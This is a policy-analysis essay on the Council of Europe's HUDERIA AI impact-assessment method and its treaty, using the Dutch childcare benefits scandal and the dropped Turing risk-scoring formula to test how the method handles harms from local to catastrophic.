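# The Council of Europe's HUDERIA methodology and large-scale risks from frontier AI

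## What HUDERIA is and the treaty behind it

HUDERIA, short for "human rights, democracy and the rule of law impact assessment", is a voluntary method for assessing how an artificial intelligence (AI) system may affect all three. It is published for governments and companies by the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that works mainly on human rights and is best known for the European Court of Human Rights. The Council is separate from the European Union, although every EU country belongs to it. A user of HUDERIA collects information about an AI system and its setting, consults the people it may affect, assesses the possible harms and plans how to reduce them.

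The committee that wrote HUDERIA also negotiated a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Once the treaty enters into force, it will bind the states that ratify it, but HUDERIA is not binding. The treaty helps explain HUDERIA, which takes its three subjects and much of its vocabulary of risk from the same negotiations.

### What states must do under the Framework Convention

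The Council of Europe describes the Framework Convention as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The Council's member states drafted the text with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry took part as observers. The Committee of Ministers, the Council's decision-making body, adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

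The drafters' ambitions were limited. In the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) issued with the treaty, they wrote that they meant to create no new human rights and to regulate neither AI technology as such nor every aspect of its use. They wanted states to carry their existing obligations over to AI. (The explanatory report is a commentary and has no authority as an interpretation of the treaty, but it is the best evidence of what the drafters had in mind.)

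Article 5 of the treaty requires each Party, meaning each state or organisation that has ratified it, to have measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to "undermine the integrity, independence and effectiveness of democratic institutions and processes" (Council of Europe, 2024). This includes the separation of powers, judicial independence and access to justice. A second paragraph covers democratic processes, including people's fair access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. The duty is fairly soft because the measures only have to seek a result, whereas measures under Article 4, on human rights, have to "ensure" one.

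The drafters acknowledged that "democratic institutions and processes" has no agreed definition, and listed things a state might want to protect, including checks and balances between the branches of government, effective oversight of the executive, political pluralism, free and fair elections and the rights of political minorities. The dangers they mentioned included disinformation, AI that influences court rulings, unlawful surveillance and a loss of the public trust on which democratic government depends. Several of these dangers are hard to describe as an injury to any particular citizen. If a government used AI to escape parliamentary scrutiny, Article 5 would be relevant even if nobody could name a victim.

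Article 16, on risk management, is the part of the treaty closest to HUDERIA. Each Party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must consider the severity and probability of potential impacts, the system's "context and intended use" and, where appropriate, the views of people whose rights are at stake. Assessment must continue throughout a system's life, with monitoring, written records and, where appropriate, testing before first use and after any significant change. In their commentary, the drafters added duration and reversibility to the factors assessors should weigh. They also wrote of enabling "a methodology with concrete and objective criteria", although the treaty does not contain one.

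The last paragraph of Article 16 is the strongest. If a Party considers certain uses of AI incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, it must assess the need for "a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures". It does not have to impose a ban, and each Party decides for itself which uses are incompatible. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, a state should consider a ban only where it finds an unacceptable risk. The state should first check whether it can mitigate that risk, and should provide for a review so that it can lift the ban later.

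The wording of Article 16 raises a difficulty for the most capable AI models. Its opening paragraph covers almost any hazard, because it refers to risks "posed by artificial intelligence systems" without limiting them to a particular use. But the paragraph on bans refers to "certain uses", and the instructions for assessment focus on the intended use. That focus suits a system that a city buys to rank housing applications, but it suits a general-purpose model less well, because the developer cannot list everything people will do with the model, and the most harmful use may be one that nobody intended.

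### What Article 3 leaves out

Article 3 requires Parties to apply the treaty to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, including most companies that develop AI, a Party can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. The drafters accepted that such measures might be administrative or even voluntary. Each Party must declare which option it will use.

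Three kinds of activity fall wholly or partly outside:

- **National security.** A Party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, whoever carries them out. Those activities must still comply with international law and respect the country's democratic institutions. Ordinary police work stays within the treaty as long as national security is not at stake, and so do dual-use systems insofar as their intended use lies elsewhere.
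- **National defence.** Defence matters are outside the treaty altogether. The drafters took this exclusion from the Council of Europe's own Statute, under which the organisation does not deal with defence. Other international law continues to apply.
- **Research and development.** The treaty does not apply to research on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or a similar activity could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once a developer makes a system available, the drafters expected it in principle to comply, and that expectation extends back to how the developer designed and built it.

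These exclusions cover much of what worries people about powerful AI: military systems, intelligence work and models still inside the laboratory. The research exclusion is the hardest to apply. Neither the article nor the drafters' commentary on it defines "made available for use", so it is unclear whether a model has left the research stage when a company's staff rely on it every day but the public cannot use it. The exception for risky testing could matter a great deal, since a test that gets out of control may do damage outside the laboratory. The research exclusion also does not affect Article 25, under which Parties are to exchange information about significant risks, including those that arise in research.

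### Signatures, ratifications and entry into force

As of December 2026, the treaty is not in force. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In late October, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still listed 21 signatories, made up of 20 states and the EU. Fifteen of the 20 states are members of the Council of Europe, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. No EU member state is listed in its own name.

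Only the EU has ratified the treaty. It did so on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026), after the European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). To enter into force, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*), and the EU is not a member state. The treaty's final clauses then require a three-month waiting period, so even if there had been enough ratifications in November, the treaty would not be in force yet.

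Signatories' declarations show how much the treatment of private companies may vary. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations directly to companies. Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures". The EU will apply the treaty to companies through the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, according to the declaration reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database. For companies operating in the EU, ratification therefore mostly relies on a law that already existed, and it does not require any of them to use HUDERIA.

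### HUDERIA's legal standing

The committee that adopted HUDERIA described it in the Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) as "stand-alone" guidance without legal effect, neither mandatory nor "intended as an interpretive aid" for the Framework Convention. HUDERIA is therefore not an authority on what Article 16 of the treaty requires of states, and a state does not have to adopt it to comply with that article. A state may use another framework, such as the one published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, provided it meets the treaty's own baseline for risk management.

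Users may also change the order of HUDERIA's elements, adapt them or use only some of them. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* page repeats that states may use the guidance "in whole or in part".

The exclusions in Article 3 therefore do not bind someone who chooses to use HUDERIA, because they limit the obligations that states accept under the treaty, not what an assessor may examine. A company could run HUDERIA on a model it has not released, and a defence ministry could run it on a system for choosing targets. If HUDERIA misses a hazard in such a system, the fault must lie in the method rather than in the treaty's exclusions.

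The same freedom also lets a company skip the questions about democracy, or ignore HUDERIA entirely, without objection from any authority. However good the method is, its practical value depends on who adopts it and how seriously they apply it.

### How HUDERIA came about

Work began in 2019, when the Council of Europe set up an Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which sat until 2021, to study whether a treaty on AI was feasible. The committee's policy development group commissioned the Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and AI, to turn an outline for an impact assessment into a full proposal. The institute's 2021 framework (the Turing proposal) was considerably more detailed than the method eventually developed from it, and included a numerical score for each possible harm.

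A successor body, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, took over in 2022. It negotiated the Framework Convention first, then adopted the HUDERIA Methodology on 28 November 2024, about twelve weeks after the treaty opened for signature. The Methodology sets out the general procedure. The COBRA (context-based risk analysis) Resources followed on 5 November 2025. They list questions, areas of concern and sectors to help an assessor through the first stage. In April 2026 the Council published both parts in one volume.

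The official record is inconsistent about whether the Committee of Ministers approved the COBRA Resources. According to the published volume, the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), the Committee "approved" the Methodology on 26 February 2025 and the COBRA Resources on 25 February 2026. A news item from the later date, the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026), also uses "approved". But the formal decision of that day on the *HUDERIA Model* (2026) records only that the ministers' deputies "took note" of the COBRA Resources. When an intergovernmental body takes note of a document, it usually means that the body acknowledges the document without endorsing it. HUDERIA has no legal effect either way, but the difference suggests some caution about presenting the COBRA Resources as the agreed position of 46 governments.

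### Frontier models, systemic hazards and catastrophic hazards

The treaty's drafters named the Bletchley Declaration among the texts that inspired the negotiations. Governments issued that declaration in November 2023 at the first AI Safety Summit, which was largely about the dangers of the most advanced AI models. Little of this concern appears in the treaty itself. The words "frontier", "systemic" and "catastrophic" do not occur in its first 26 articles, which contain all of its substantive obligations, so their definitions must come from elsewhere.

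A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and people can use it for many tasks that its developer did not choose. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one when it appeared in 2023. It could draft a contract, correct a computer program or explain a chemistry paper. Newer models have long since surpassed it, so it is no longer a frontier model.

A *systemic hazard* is a source of harm to institutions, or to society as a whole, that cannot be reduced to separate harms to identifiable people. Suppose AI-generated falsehoods become so common before an election that much of the public stops believing the official count. Officials have still counted each voter's ballot correctly, but the election no longer settles who governs.

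A *catastrophic hazard* is a source of possible harm on the scale of mass death or the lasting loss of self-government. Many such hazards seem unlikely in any given year. One example is a model that could help a small group make a biological weapon able to kill millions. A permanent seizure of power with the help of AI would be both a systemic and a catastrophic hazard.

It is unclear how HUDERIA would handle hazards like these. The treaty negotiations give grounds for optimism, because the drafters treated democracy and the rule of law as things to protect alongside individual rights. The Council of Europe's explanatory report also says that some effects of AI could amount to human rights violations "throughout the whole society" and could damage trust between citizens and government. But the examples in the same passage are welfare benefits, credit checks, recruitment, border control, policing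 and targeted advertising. These are all particular uses of AI, and in most of them someone receives a decision and can, at least in principle, complain about it.

The question is whether an assessor who follows HUDERIA in good faith would register a systemic or catastrophic hazard from a frontier model, or only harms to identifiable people from a particular use. To register a hazard, the assessor needs a heading to record it under, a reason to look for it, a way to judge its severity and probability, and grounds for acting on the result. Five cases can test this: a welfare scandal, an annulled election, a seizure of power, a small chance of mass death, and a break-in by AI agents. The welfare scandal comes first because the method should work best on that kind of harm.

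## A welfare fraud system: how the method works on the kind of AI it was written for

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In 2005 the Netherlands introduced an allowance that reimburses working and studying parents for part of the cost of childcare. Families on low incomes could get back as much as 96% of what they spent, and those on high incomes about a third. The tax authority paid the allowance in advance, based on the parents' own estimate, and worked out afterwards how much they were entitled to. It checked very little before paying, so nearly everyone who applied received money and mistakes were discovered later.

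The authority used a "risk-classification model" to pick out suspect applications. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs how it worked from the findings of the Dutch Data Protection Authority and from parliamentary and ministerial papers. The developers had compared past applications that officials considered correct with others they considered incorrect. The model contained several dozen risk factors, each worth a number of points, and the total was the applicant's risk score. It also adjusted itself as it processed new examples. The authority approved low-scoring applications automatically. It suspended payments to the highest-scoring applicants and passed their files to an official, who could label the applicants fraudsters but could not see why their scores were high. One of the risk factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and those who were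 not received a higher score.

A high score did much more damage because the authority reclaimed more than it had overpaid. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, described this as an "all or nothing approach" in its *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021). Parents who could not prove the hours of childcare they had used, or that they had paid their own share, had to repay the allowance for the entire year, and the authority could go back five years. Some families had received about €30,000 a year. If a parent labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, the authority assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking, and refused to let the parent repay in instalments. The authority also had a motive to reclaim as much as possible, because it had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself.

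Nobody knows exactly how many families suffered, but 42,000 parents had come forward by June 2021, according to Amnesty International. Between 2012 and 2019 the authority accused some 25,000 to 35,000 people of intent or gross negligence. In 94% of cases the accusation later proved unjustified, because there was no clear evidence, or officials had not properly recorded their reasons or had not given them to the parents. Families fell into debt, some lost their homes, and others suffered mental illness or divorce.

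In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a Dutch parliamentary committee found breaches of basic principles of the rule of law and blamed the legislature and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned a month later. Amnesty International concluded that the model amounted to racial profiling. The government replied that taking citizenship into account did not make nationality a risk factor. That is hard to accept, because non-citizens scored higher for being non-citizens. The Data Protection Authority had already found the practice discriminatory and unlawful in July 2020.

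The Dutch parliament asked the Venice Commission for an opinion. The Commission called the shortcomings "serious and systemic" and found that they involved all branches of government. It also considered the Netherlands a well-functioning state whose safeguards had eventually worked, though much too slowly. *Grinding the Orange Axe* (2021), a commentary on the legal website Verfassungsblog, criticised the opinion as evasive.

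Amnesty International acknowledged that the model was only one part of this. Officials also discriminated in their own decisions. After a fraud alert concerning 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. Assessing only the AI system could have prevented some of the harm, but probably not all of it.

### Scoping and risk factors

The tax authority did not assess the model's effects on human rights before using it. Had it followed HUDERIA, it would have worked through four elements: a context-based risk analysis (COBRA), consultation with the people affected, a fuller assessment of risks and impacts, and a mitigation plan. Reviews would then have continued for as long as the system existed. This comparison favours HUDERIA somewhat, because HUDERIA was written after the scandal and several of its examples concern welfare benefits.

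COBRA begins with scoping. A team of technical and non-technical members writes down what the system is for, what data it uses, where it will operate and how far humans will control it. It also records whom the system may affect and who is responsible for what. For the Dutch model, everything except the purpose would have been quick to record. The tax authority said the model checked for inaccuracy and did not call it fraud detection, although its own policy documents treated such checks as a way to catch fraud early. An assessor who accepted the official description would have treated the model as a tool for finding clerical errors.

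Next, the team looks for risk factors, meaning features of a system or its setting that go with a higher chance of harm, whether or not they cause it. The Council of Europe provides three lists of questions for this purpose: A for the setting in which the system will be applied, B for its design and development, and C for its deployment. (The lists of areas and sectors used later are E and F. The drafting committee considered a list D but left it out.)

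List A would have produced warnings almost immediately. It includes questions about whether the system plays a significant role in a high-impact field, how many people it could affect and for how long, whether the field has a history of discrimination, and whether children may feel the effects. Its example of a system with national reach is a classifier that a government uses to determine eligibility for social benefits. It illustrates harm to vulnerable groups with a risk-assessment tool that social workers use to decide on access to benefits.

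List B's question about features related to protected characteristics, and "proxies" for them, would have led the team to the citizenship factor. A proxy is seemingly neutral information, such as a postcode, that correlates with something like ethnicity. Removing the citizenship factor might not have been enough. If officials had searched foreign parents' files more thoroughly in the past, they would have found more errors there, and a model trained on those results could have reproduced the pattern from other data. The Venice Commission recommended keeping anonymised training data so that investigators could look for such bias later. List B also covers the choice of performance measures. If the team had counted only the incorrect applications it caught, it would have missed the honest parents it had wrongly stopped paying.

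List C deals with the staff who operate the system and how much control they really have. It includes a warning about "illusory" oversight, where people nominally supervise a system but in practice rely on its output. Dutch officials reviewed every high-scoring file, but they saw only a score, without an explanation. Their review even weakened the parents' legal position. Amnesty International interpreted EU data protection law as giving people a right to meaningful information about an algorithm's logic only if the decision is fully automated. Under that interpretation, parents whom the system approved automatically had this right, but parents it selected for investigation did not, because an official had looked at their files.

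### Mapping the impacts and deciding whether to build

In the third step of COBRA, the assessor maps possible impacts using list E, which describes 17 areas of concern, and list F, which gives the areas likely to matter in each sector. Public benefits fall under "family life and social care", for which list F suggests seven areas, including privacy, equality, property, social protection and children. The entry on social protection (area 13) comes close to describing the Dutch affair. It covers AI that detects wrongly paid benefits that the authority is entitled to reclaim, and notes that the consequences of mistakes "can be severe and often affect persons in vulnerable situations in particular".

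The assessor describes each impact, makes a first estimate of how severe and how probable it is, and then does triage, the last step of COBRA. Triage determines how much further assessment the system needs. The assessor may stop if the impacts are insignificant or unlikely, or if the system is incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law and should not go ahead. If the potential impacts are serious, as they were here, the other three elements may be justified.

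Triage also includes the "zero questions", which are meant to establish whether the benefits of building or deploying a system outweigh its risks. There are six, and most would have caused the tax authority difficulty:

- **Is AI appropriate for the problem, compared with existing methods?** The authority could have verified more applications before paying. Parents would then have learned of a mistake before they depended on the money.
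- **Will the system meet the deployer's needs?** It might have found more incorrect applications, but a score could not distinguish a fraudster from a parent who had forgotten a signature.
- **Will its effects be equitable across groups?** They could not be while non-citizens received extra points.
- **Are the data good enough?** That depended on how fairly officials had judged past applications.
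- **Are there enough staff and resources to manage the risks?** Parents with complaints had to go through a telephone call centre, and objections took far too long.
- **Could someone misuse the system or use it beyond its purpose?** A check for errors had already become a basis for accusing people of fraud.

The first question might have changed the most. The government toughened its approach after a criminal scheme was discovered in 2013. Ringleaders had brought people to the Netherlands to register as residents, claim housing and healthcare subsidies, and go home. Families who had lived in the country for years and sent their children to a real childminder were a different problem. The underlying question is still open more than a decade later. In May 2026 a Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to a headline on the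 NL Times page *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

None of the zero questions has a pass mark, however. The user weighs benefits against risks, and in 2013 the user would have been an agency under strong political pressure to catch fraudsters. It seems quite possible that the agency would have answered all six questions and built the model anyway, perhaps without the citizenship factor, which would still have been an improvement.

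### Consulting the families

The second element of HUDERIA is stakeholder engagement, which the Council of Europe treats as optional. In its five steps, the team identifies who may be affected, reflects on the limits of its own perspective, sets objectives for the consultation, chooses a method and carries it out. The team should give particular attention to people who face disproportionate risk, are especially vulnerable to harm or have little influence over the system. In the Dutch case, these would have been low-income parents and parents with a migrant background, who were often the same people.

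In the second of these steps, which HUDERIA calls "positionality reflection", team members consider how their own background, training and institution affect what they notice. This might have been useful here. The government had moved responsibility for the allowance from social services to the tax authority, which, the Venice Commission observed, was experienced in collecting money rather than paying it out. A tax official could easily regard a demand for €20,000 as routine, and a single parent on the minimum wage could have explained what it would mean to receive one.

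Consultation would also have brought in facts the authority did not have or did not want to hear. Case managers had warned about the effects of its policies, but their superiors either never received the warnings or ignored them. From 2013, staff apparently had instructions not to help parents under investigation. An agency that treated its employees and clients this way might not have consulted anybody, and HUDERIA would have allowed it to skip the step. The supporting materials for this element, including questions to help a team decide whom to consult, were still unwritten when the Council of Europe published the method in April 2026.

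### Assessing the harm: four variables and no formula

In the third element, the assessor first works out how each impact could occur. For the Dutch families, the sequence would have been roughly as follows. A high score stops the payments. An official finds a missing document and, with no reason to doubt the score, treats the parent as a fraudster. The authority reclaims several years of allowance in full and refuses instalments, so the parent can no longer pay the rent.

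Most of the links in this chain are rules and decisions made by people, not calculations made by the model. HUDERIA is supposed to cover them, because its "socio-technical" approach includes law, institutions and human choices in the assessment. But its questions give little help with this problem. The question about law in list A covers the regulations and standards that apply to the AI system, but not whether the law that the system helps to enforce is too harsh. An assessor would have had to make that connection without prompting from the list.

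Once the chain is clear, the assessor evaluates four variables, for which the Council of Europe provides definitions.

*Scale* means the seriousness of the harm, not the number of victims. The assessor considers who would suffer most and why. A suspended payment could lead to eviction for parents with little money, while a family with savings could manage without it. Low-income parents also tended to owe more because they had received larger allowances. The scale was therefore high, and highest for the poorest families.

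*Scope* covers how many people are affected and for how long. The assessor also considers exposure (the proportion of a group that suffers the impact) and effects that build up over time or in combination with other systems. The Dutch affair involved tens of thousands of parents, as well as their children, and lasted for years. Exposure was uneven. Every applicant without Dutch citizenship received a higher score, but only some of them lost their allowance.

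*Reversibility* is how far affected people can return to their earlier situation or an equivalent one, taking into account the effort required. The state can return money, cancel a debt and find a family another home, though perhaps not in the same neighbourhood. It can do very little to reverse a divorce. Reversibility also declined with time. A wrongly suspended payment was easy to correct in the first month but much harder to remedy after the family had lost its home.

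*Probability* is the likelihood that the impact will occur, which the assessor estimates from data, judgement and knowledge of the context. In this case it would have differed between harms. Unequal scoring was certain because the developers had built it in. A small trial could have shown how often the model selected honest parents. The likelihood of eviction was harder to estimate, but large debts were a realistic possibility, since about 15% of parents faced high repayment demands, according to the parliamentary inquiry.

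The first three variables together make up *severity*. Unlike the Turing proposal, HUDERIA contains no scores, weights or thresholds for any of the four. It also doesn't prescribe how to combine them. The authorities or the project team decide whether to devise a formula, draw up a risk matrix, write a set of rules or simply use their judgement. The Council of Europe offers only two suggestions. A combined measure for human rights might take into account grave harms to a few people as well as minor harms to many, and one for democracy and the rule of law might take into account widespread and lasting effects on people, institutions and society.

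This freedom would probably not have mattered much in the Dutch case. The harm was grave, widespread, hard to undo and fairly likely, so almost any reasonable way of combining the variables would have put it near the top. A formula matters more when the variables conflict, as when a harm would be extremely serious but is very improbable. Even in the Dutch case, though, nothing in the text would have stopped a team determined to approve the system from giving a low weight to the few cases that ended in eviction and calling the remaining harm an administrative inconvenience.

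### Mitigation and review

The fourth element is a mitigation plan. HUDERIA ranks measures in a "mitigation hierarchy", which places preventing harm above repairing it. The last column of the table shows how each option would apply to the childcare allowance.

| Option | Meaning in HUDERIA | What it could have meant for the families |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Change the system, or the process behind it, at the outset so that the harm does not occur | Leave out citizenship, verify entitlement before paying, or do without the model |
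| Mitigate | Change the system or process to minimise the harm | Continue payments during an investigation, show officials the reasons for a score, reclaim only the overpaid amount |
| Restore | Return people to their earlier situation or an equivalent one | Cancel wrongful debts, remove fraud labels, resume the allowance |
| Compensate | Provide compensation, in money or in kind, where feasible and where other measures are impossible or ineffective | Pay damages to parents and children |

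Only the first two options are relevant before a system is in use, but afterwards a user may need all four at once. The plan should set out who is responsible for each measure and, where appropriate, how affected people can obtain a remedy. The Council of Europe recommends giving them clear information that they can use to challenge a decision. Dutch parents did not get such information, and many who asked which document was missing or which figure was wrong received no answer.

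The Dutch government ended up relying heavily on the last option. It promised at least €30,000 to every parent wrongly accused of fraud, and by June 2021 it had paid 19,000 of the 42,000 who had come forward. Poor cooperation between agencies and complicated procedures slowed the remaining payments, and some parents faced waiting years. Amnesty International objected that a fixed sum ignored individual circumstances and offered no effective redress for the discrimination. These difficulties are a good argument for HUDERIA's order of preference.

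HUDERIA then requires repeated assessment, which it calls iterative review, because a system and its surroundings change. Several events could have prompted the tax authority to carry out a new assessment. Parliament heard about the high level of repayments in September 2014. In 2016 and 2017, four advisory bodies warned that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble. In August 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families, and in the same year the tax authority's own chief legal adviser wrote a memo about serious problems in the scheme. However, HUDERIA lets the user decide what triggers a new assessment, so the authority could also have carried on without one.

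Amnesty International argued that an impact assessment before and during the model's use would have enabled the authority to identify and reduce the risks. This is convincing for the citizenship factor, which any competent assessor would have found, but less convincing for the recovery policy. The authority already had the information that an assessment of that policy would have given it, because the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, had advised it in 2009 to assess parents' cases individually. It chose a stricter reading of the law.

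### Why this case is tractable

HUDERIA fits the affair well because a single public body decided what the system would do, held the data and acted on the results. That body could therefore answer nearly every question in the lists, and it had the power to change the system or switch it off. The fit has little to do with how advanced the model was.

The model also had one purpose. An assessor could trace what would happen to a parent with a high score and compare that with the reason for building the system. The people at risk were known too, because each had filed an application. The authority could have checked a sample of their files, compared error rates for citizens and non-citizens, or telephoned some of the parents. The first harm was usually a loss of money, so the state could identify the victims and pay them back, even if it could not repair everything that followed.

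Each part of the method depends on at least one of these features. Scoping starts from a purpose, consultation requires people to consult, and reversibility is defined by whether the people affected can recover. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so its developer may have very little of this information.

### The failure of the courts and parliament

The parliamentary inquiry condemned both the harm to the families and the failure of the institutions that should have protected them. Parliament had passed a law that gave officials no discretion to soften repayment demands and contained only a very limited hardship clause, although the Council of State had warned against leaving out a proper one. Few members of parliament pursued the problem before 2019. The government made this harder by not giving parliament the full text of the 2017 memo until December 2020.

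The courts did not correct the problem either. Some parents won in the lower courts, but the tax authority appealed to the judicial division of the Council of State, which was the highest court for these cases and is separate from the division that advises on legislation. The court upheld the all-or-nothing approach until 23 October 2019, when it ruled that the tax authority had to weigh the consequences for parents. In 2021 the head of the Data Protection Authority accused the court of discrimination (DutchNews.nl, *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal*, 2021).

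The relevant heading in HUDERIA is area 17, the rule of law. The Council of Europe defines the rule of law as a principle under which everyone, including the state, is "accountable to laws that are publicly promulgated, equally enforced and independently adjudicated". Area 17 covers courts, legislatures, the executive, the legal profession and bodies such as ombudsmen and data protection authorities. Its listed risks include damage to democratic institutions, the separation of powers, access to justice, and accountability mechanisms such as oversight of the executive.

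An assessor who relied on list F as a shortcut would probably have missed this heading, the rule of law. The entry that includes public benefits omits area 17 and also area 3, on the administration of justice, although the entry for migration and border control contains both. Working through list A would probably have led the assessor to the rule of law, because the questions there about a system's reach refer to areas 16 and 17, and one of them uses national benefit eligibility as its example.

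By considering area 17, the assessor could have identified an institutional harm. Parents did not know that an algorithm had selected them, so they could not go to court over discrimination in its scoring. Oversight bodies had trouble obtaining information about the model, and the Data Protection Authority did not officially establish until July 2020 that nationality played a part. The secrecy surrounding the AI system contributed directly to these failures of access to justice and accountability.

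The model did not cause the conduct of parliament and the Council of State. Judges were interpreting a provision on repayment, and they could have read it the same way if officials had picked the files at random. The Venice Commission compared the affair with a scandal in Norway, which it described without mentioning an algorithm. The Norwegian welfare agency misapplied the law for years, wrongly reclaimed benefits and helped send innocent people to prison. Prosecutors and courts, including the Supreme Court, had largely relied on the agency's reading of the law.

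HUDERIA is better suited to assessing what an AI system does to the rule of law than to finding out that the rule of law is already too weak for the system to be safe. An assessor could treat weak institutions as a risk factor, and the mitigation element includes a check on whether accountability mechanisms exist. But in 2013 the Netherlands had courts, an ombudsman and a parliament with a constitutional right to information, which most assessors would have counted as safeguards. An employee of the tax authority would have found it hard to predict that these would fail, and would have been even less likely to write in an official document that the authority's own interpretation of the law was unjust.

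Later reviews had a better chance of exposing the courts' failure. When the Council of State changed course in 2019, it cited the large number of similar cases it had received over the years and the serious financial consequences that had become apparent. The tax authority was a party to those cases and could have counted them much earlier. A review that treated the growing number of appeals as evidence about the system, and not just as litigation to win, might have exposed that failure while many of the families could still have kept their homes.

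## The numerical score that was proposed and dropped

The Dutch case did little to test how well HUDERIA works without a scoring formula. The Turing proposal, from which the Council of Europe developed HUDERIA, included one, and a few extreme cases show the formula's value and its faults.

*Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) proposes an assessment to help organisations comply with a future binding treaty. A project team would answer questions about its system on a digital platform, which would then produce a report with the risk factors found, a score for each possible harm and instructions on what to do next. This first stage, the "preliminary context-based risk analysis", later became COBRA.

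### How the risk index number worked

The questionnaire presented 20 possible harms, including discrimination, loss of life and interference with elections. For each one the team chose a gravity level and a likelihood. The number of people affected came from an earlier answer about the system as a whole. The score, called the risk index number, was a simple sum:

risk index number = gravity + people affected + likelihood

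Gravity and likelihood each ran from 1 to 4.

| Points | Gravity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Catastrophic | Very likely |
| 3 | Critical | Likely |
| 2 | Serious | Possible |
| 1 | Moderate or minor | Unlikely |

The number of people counted for less.

| People affected | Points |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10,000 | 0.5 |
| 10,001 to 100,000 | 1 |
| 100,001 to 1,000,000 | 1.5 |
| Over 1,000,000 | 2 |

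The top gravity level covers a wide range of disasters, including "the deprivation of the right to life", "catastrophic harm to democratic society" and "harm to the biosphere". Below it, critical harm means significant and lasting damage to things like dignity, bodily integrity or democratic society, and serious harm means temporary damage to the same things.

Totals ran from 2.5 to 10, in four bands. In every band, the team had to consult experts and stakeholders, but about different questions.

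| Risk index number | Band | What the team had to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | Low | Whether others broadly accept that the risk is low |
| 5.5 to 6 | Moderate | Whether others accept that the risk is moderate, and whether it is tolerable and reducible |
| 6.5 to 7.5 | High | Whether the risk is tolerable and reducible |
| 8 and above | Very high | Whether the team can make the risk tolerable, or whether it is unacceptable |

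The highest score for any single harm also determined how much work the team should do overall. In the top two bands, Leslie and colleagues recommended that the team manage risks with full diligence and closely involve the people affected throughout the project. If a team rated a harm as unlikely but the total was still moderate or high, the team had to check with experts and stakeholders that the probability was low.

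Even a score of 10 could not stop a project by itself. Teams were told to stop based on their answers to other questions, for example if they could not establish a legal basis for their system or if the system was on the EU's then-proposed list of prohibited AI.

A team could also answer that it was unsure how likely a harm was. It then received no score for that harm and was instructed to find out the likelihood, with outside help where appropriate, before going any further with the project. For a hazard that has never occurred, "unsure" may well be the honest answer. Under the instructions as written, that answer could have held up a project more effectively than a high score.

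### A hiring tool, one death and human extinction

The table below applies the formula to seven cases. These are new calculations, not examples from the Turing proposal, and the gravity and likelihood levels are assumptions.

| Case | Gravity | People | Likelihood | Total | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful benefit claims against 42,000 Dutch parents: critical, likely | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 | High |
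| A hiring tool that does critical harm to 500,000 people: likely | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 7.5 | High |
| One death caused by a system that affects 5,000 people: likely | 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 7.5 | High |
| One death caused by a system that affects two million people: possible | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 | Very high |
| Human extinction: unlikely | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 | High |
| Human extinction: possible | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 | Very high |
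| Human extinction: unlikely, with a longer scale for people affected | 4 | 3.5 | 1 | 8.5 | Very high |

Human extinction, if judged unlikely, gets the same score as the Dutch benefits scandal and a lower score than the hiring tool. This is partly because the scale for the number of people affected stops at one million. Up to there, each tenfold increase adds half a point. If that pattern continued, eight billion people would score 3.5 instead of 2, and unlikely extinction would rise from 7 to 8.5. On the published scale, no harm that a team considered unlikely could score more than 7, so none could reach the top band.

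Despite this limit, a team that scored extinction at 7 would still have had to take full precautions, ask whether the risk was tolerable and have others confirm the low probability. It would not have had to ask explicitly whether the risk was unacceptable. The formula would therefore have identified the hazard but ranked it too low against others, so a company with limited time might have dealt with the hiring tool first.

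Changing "unlikely" to "possible" raises the score for extinction from 7 to 8. The proposal assigned no percentages to these words, so two competent teams could easily choose different ones.

Even with a longer scale for people affected, one death and the death of everyone would still have the same gravity level. The count of people affected does not reliably separate them either, because it includes everyone the system affects, not just the victims of a particular harm. A possible single death from a system with two million users therefore scores 8, the same as possible extinction. With the longer scale, an unlikely single death from a chatbot used by over a billion people would score 8.5, the same as unlikely extinction.

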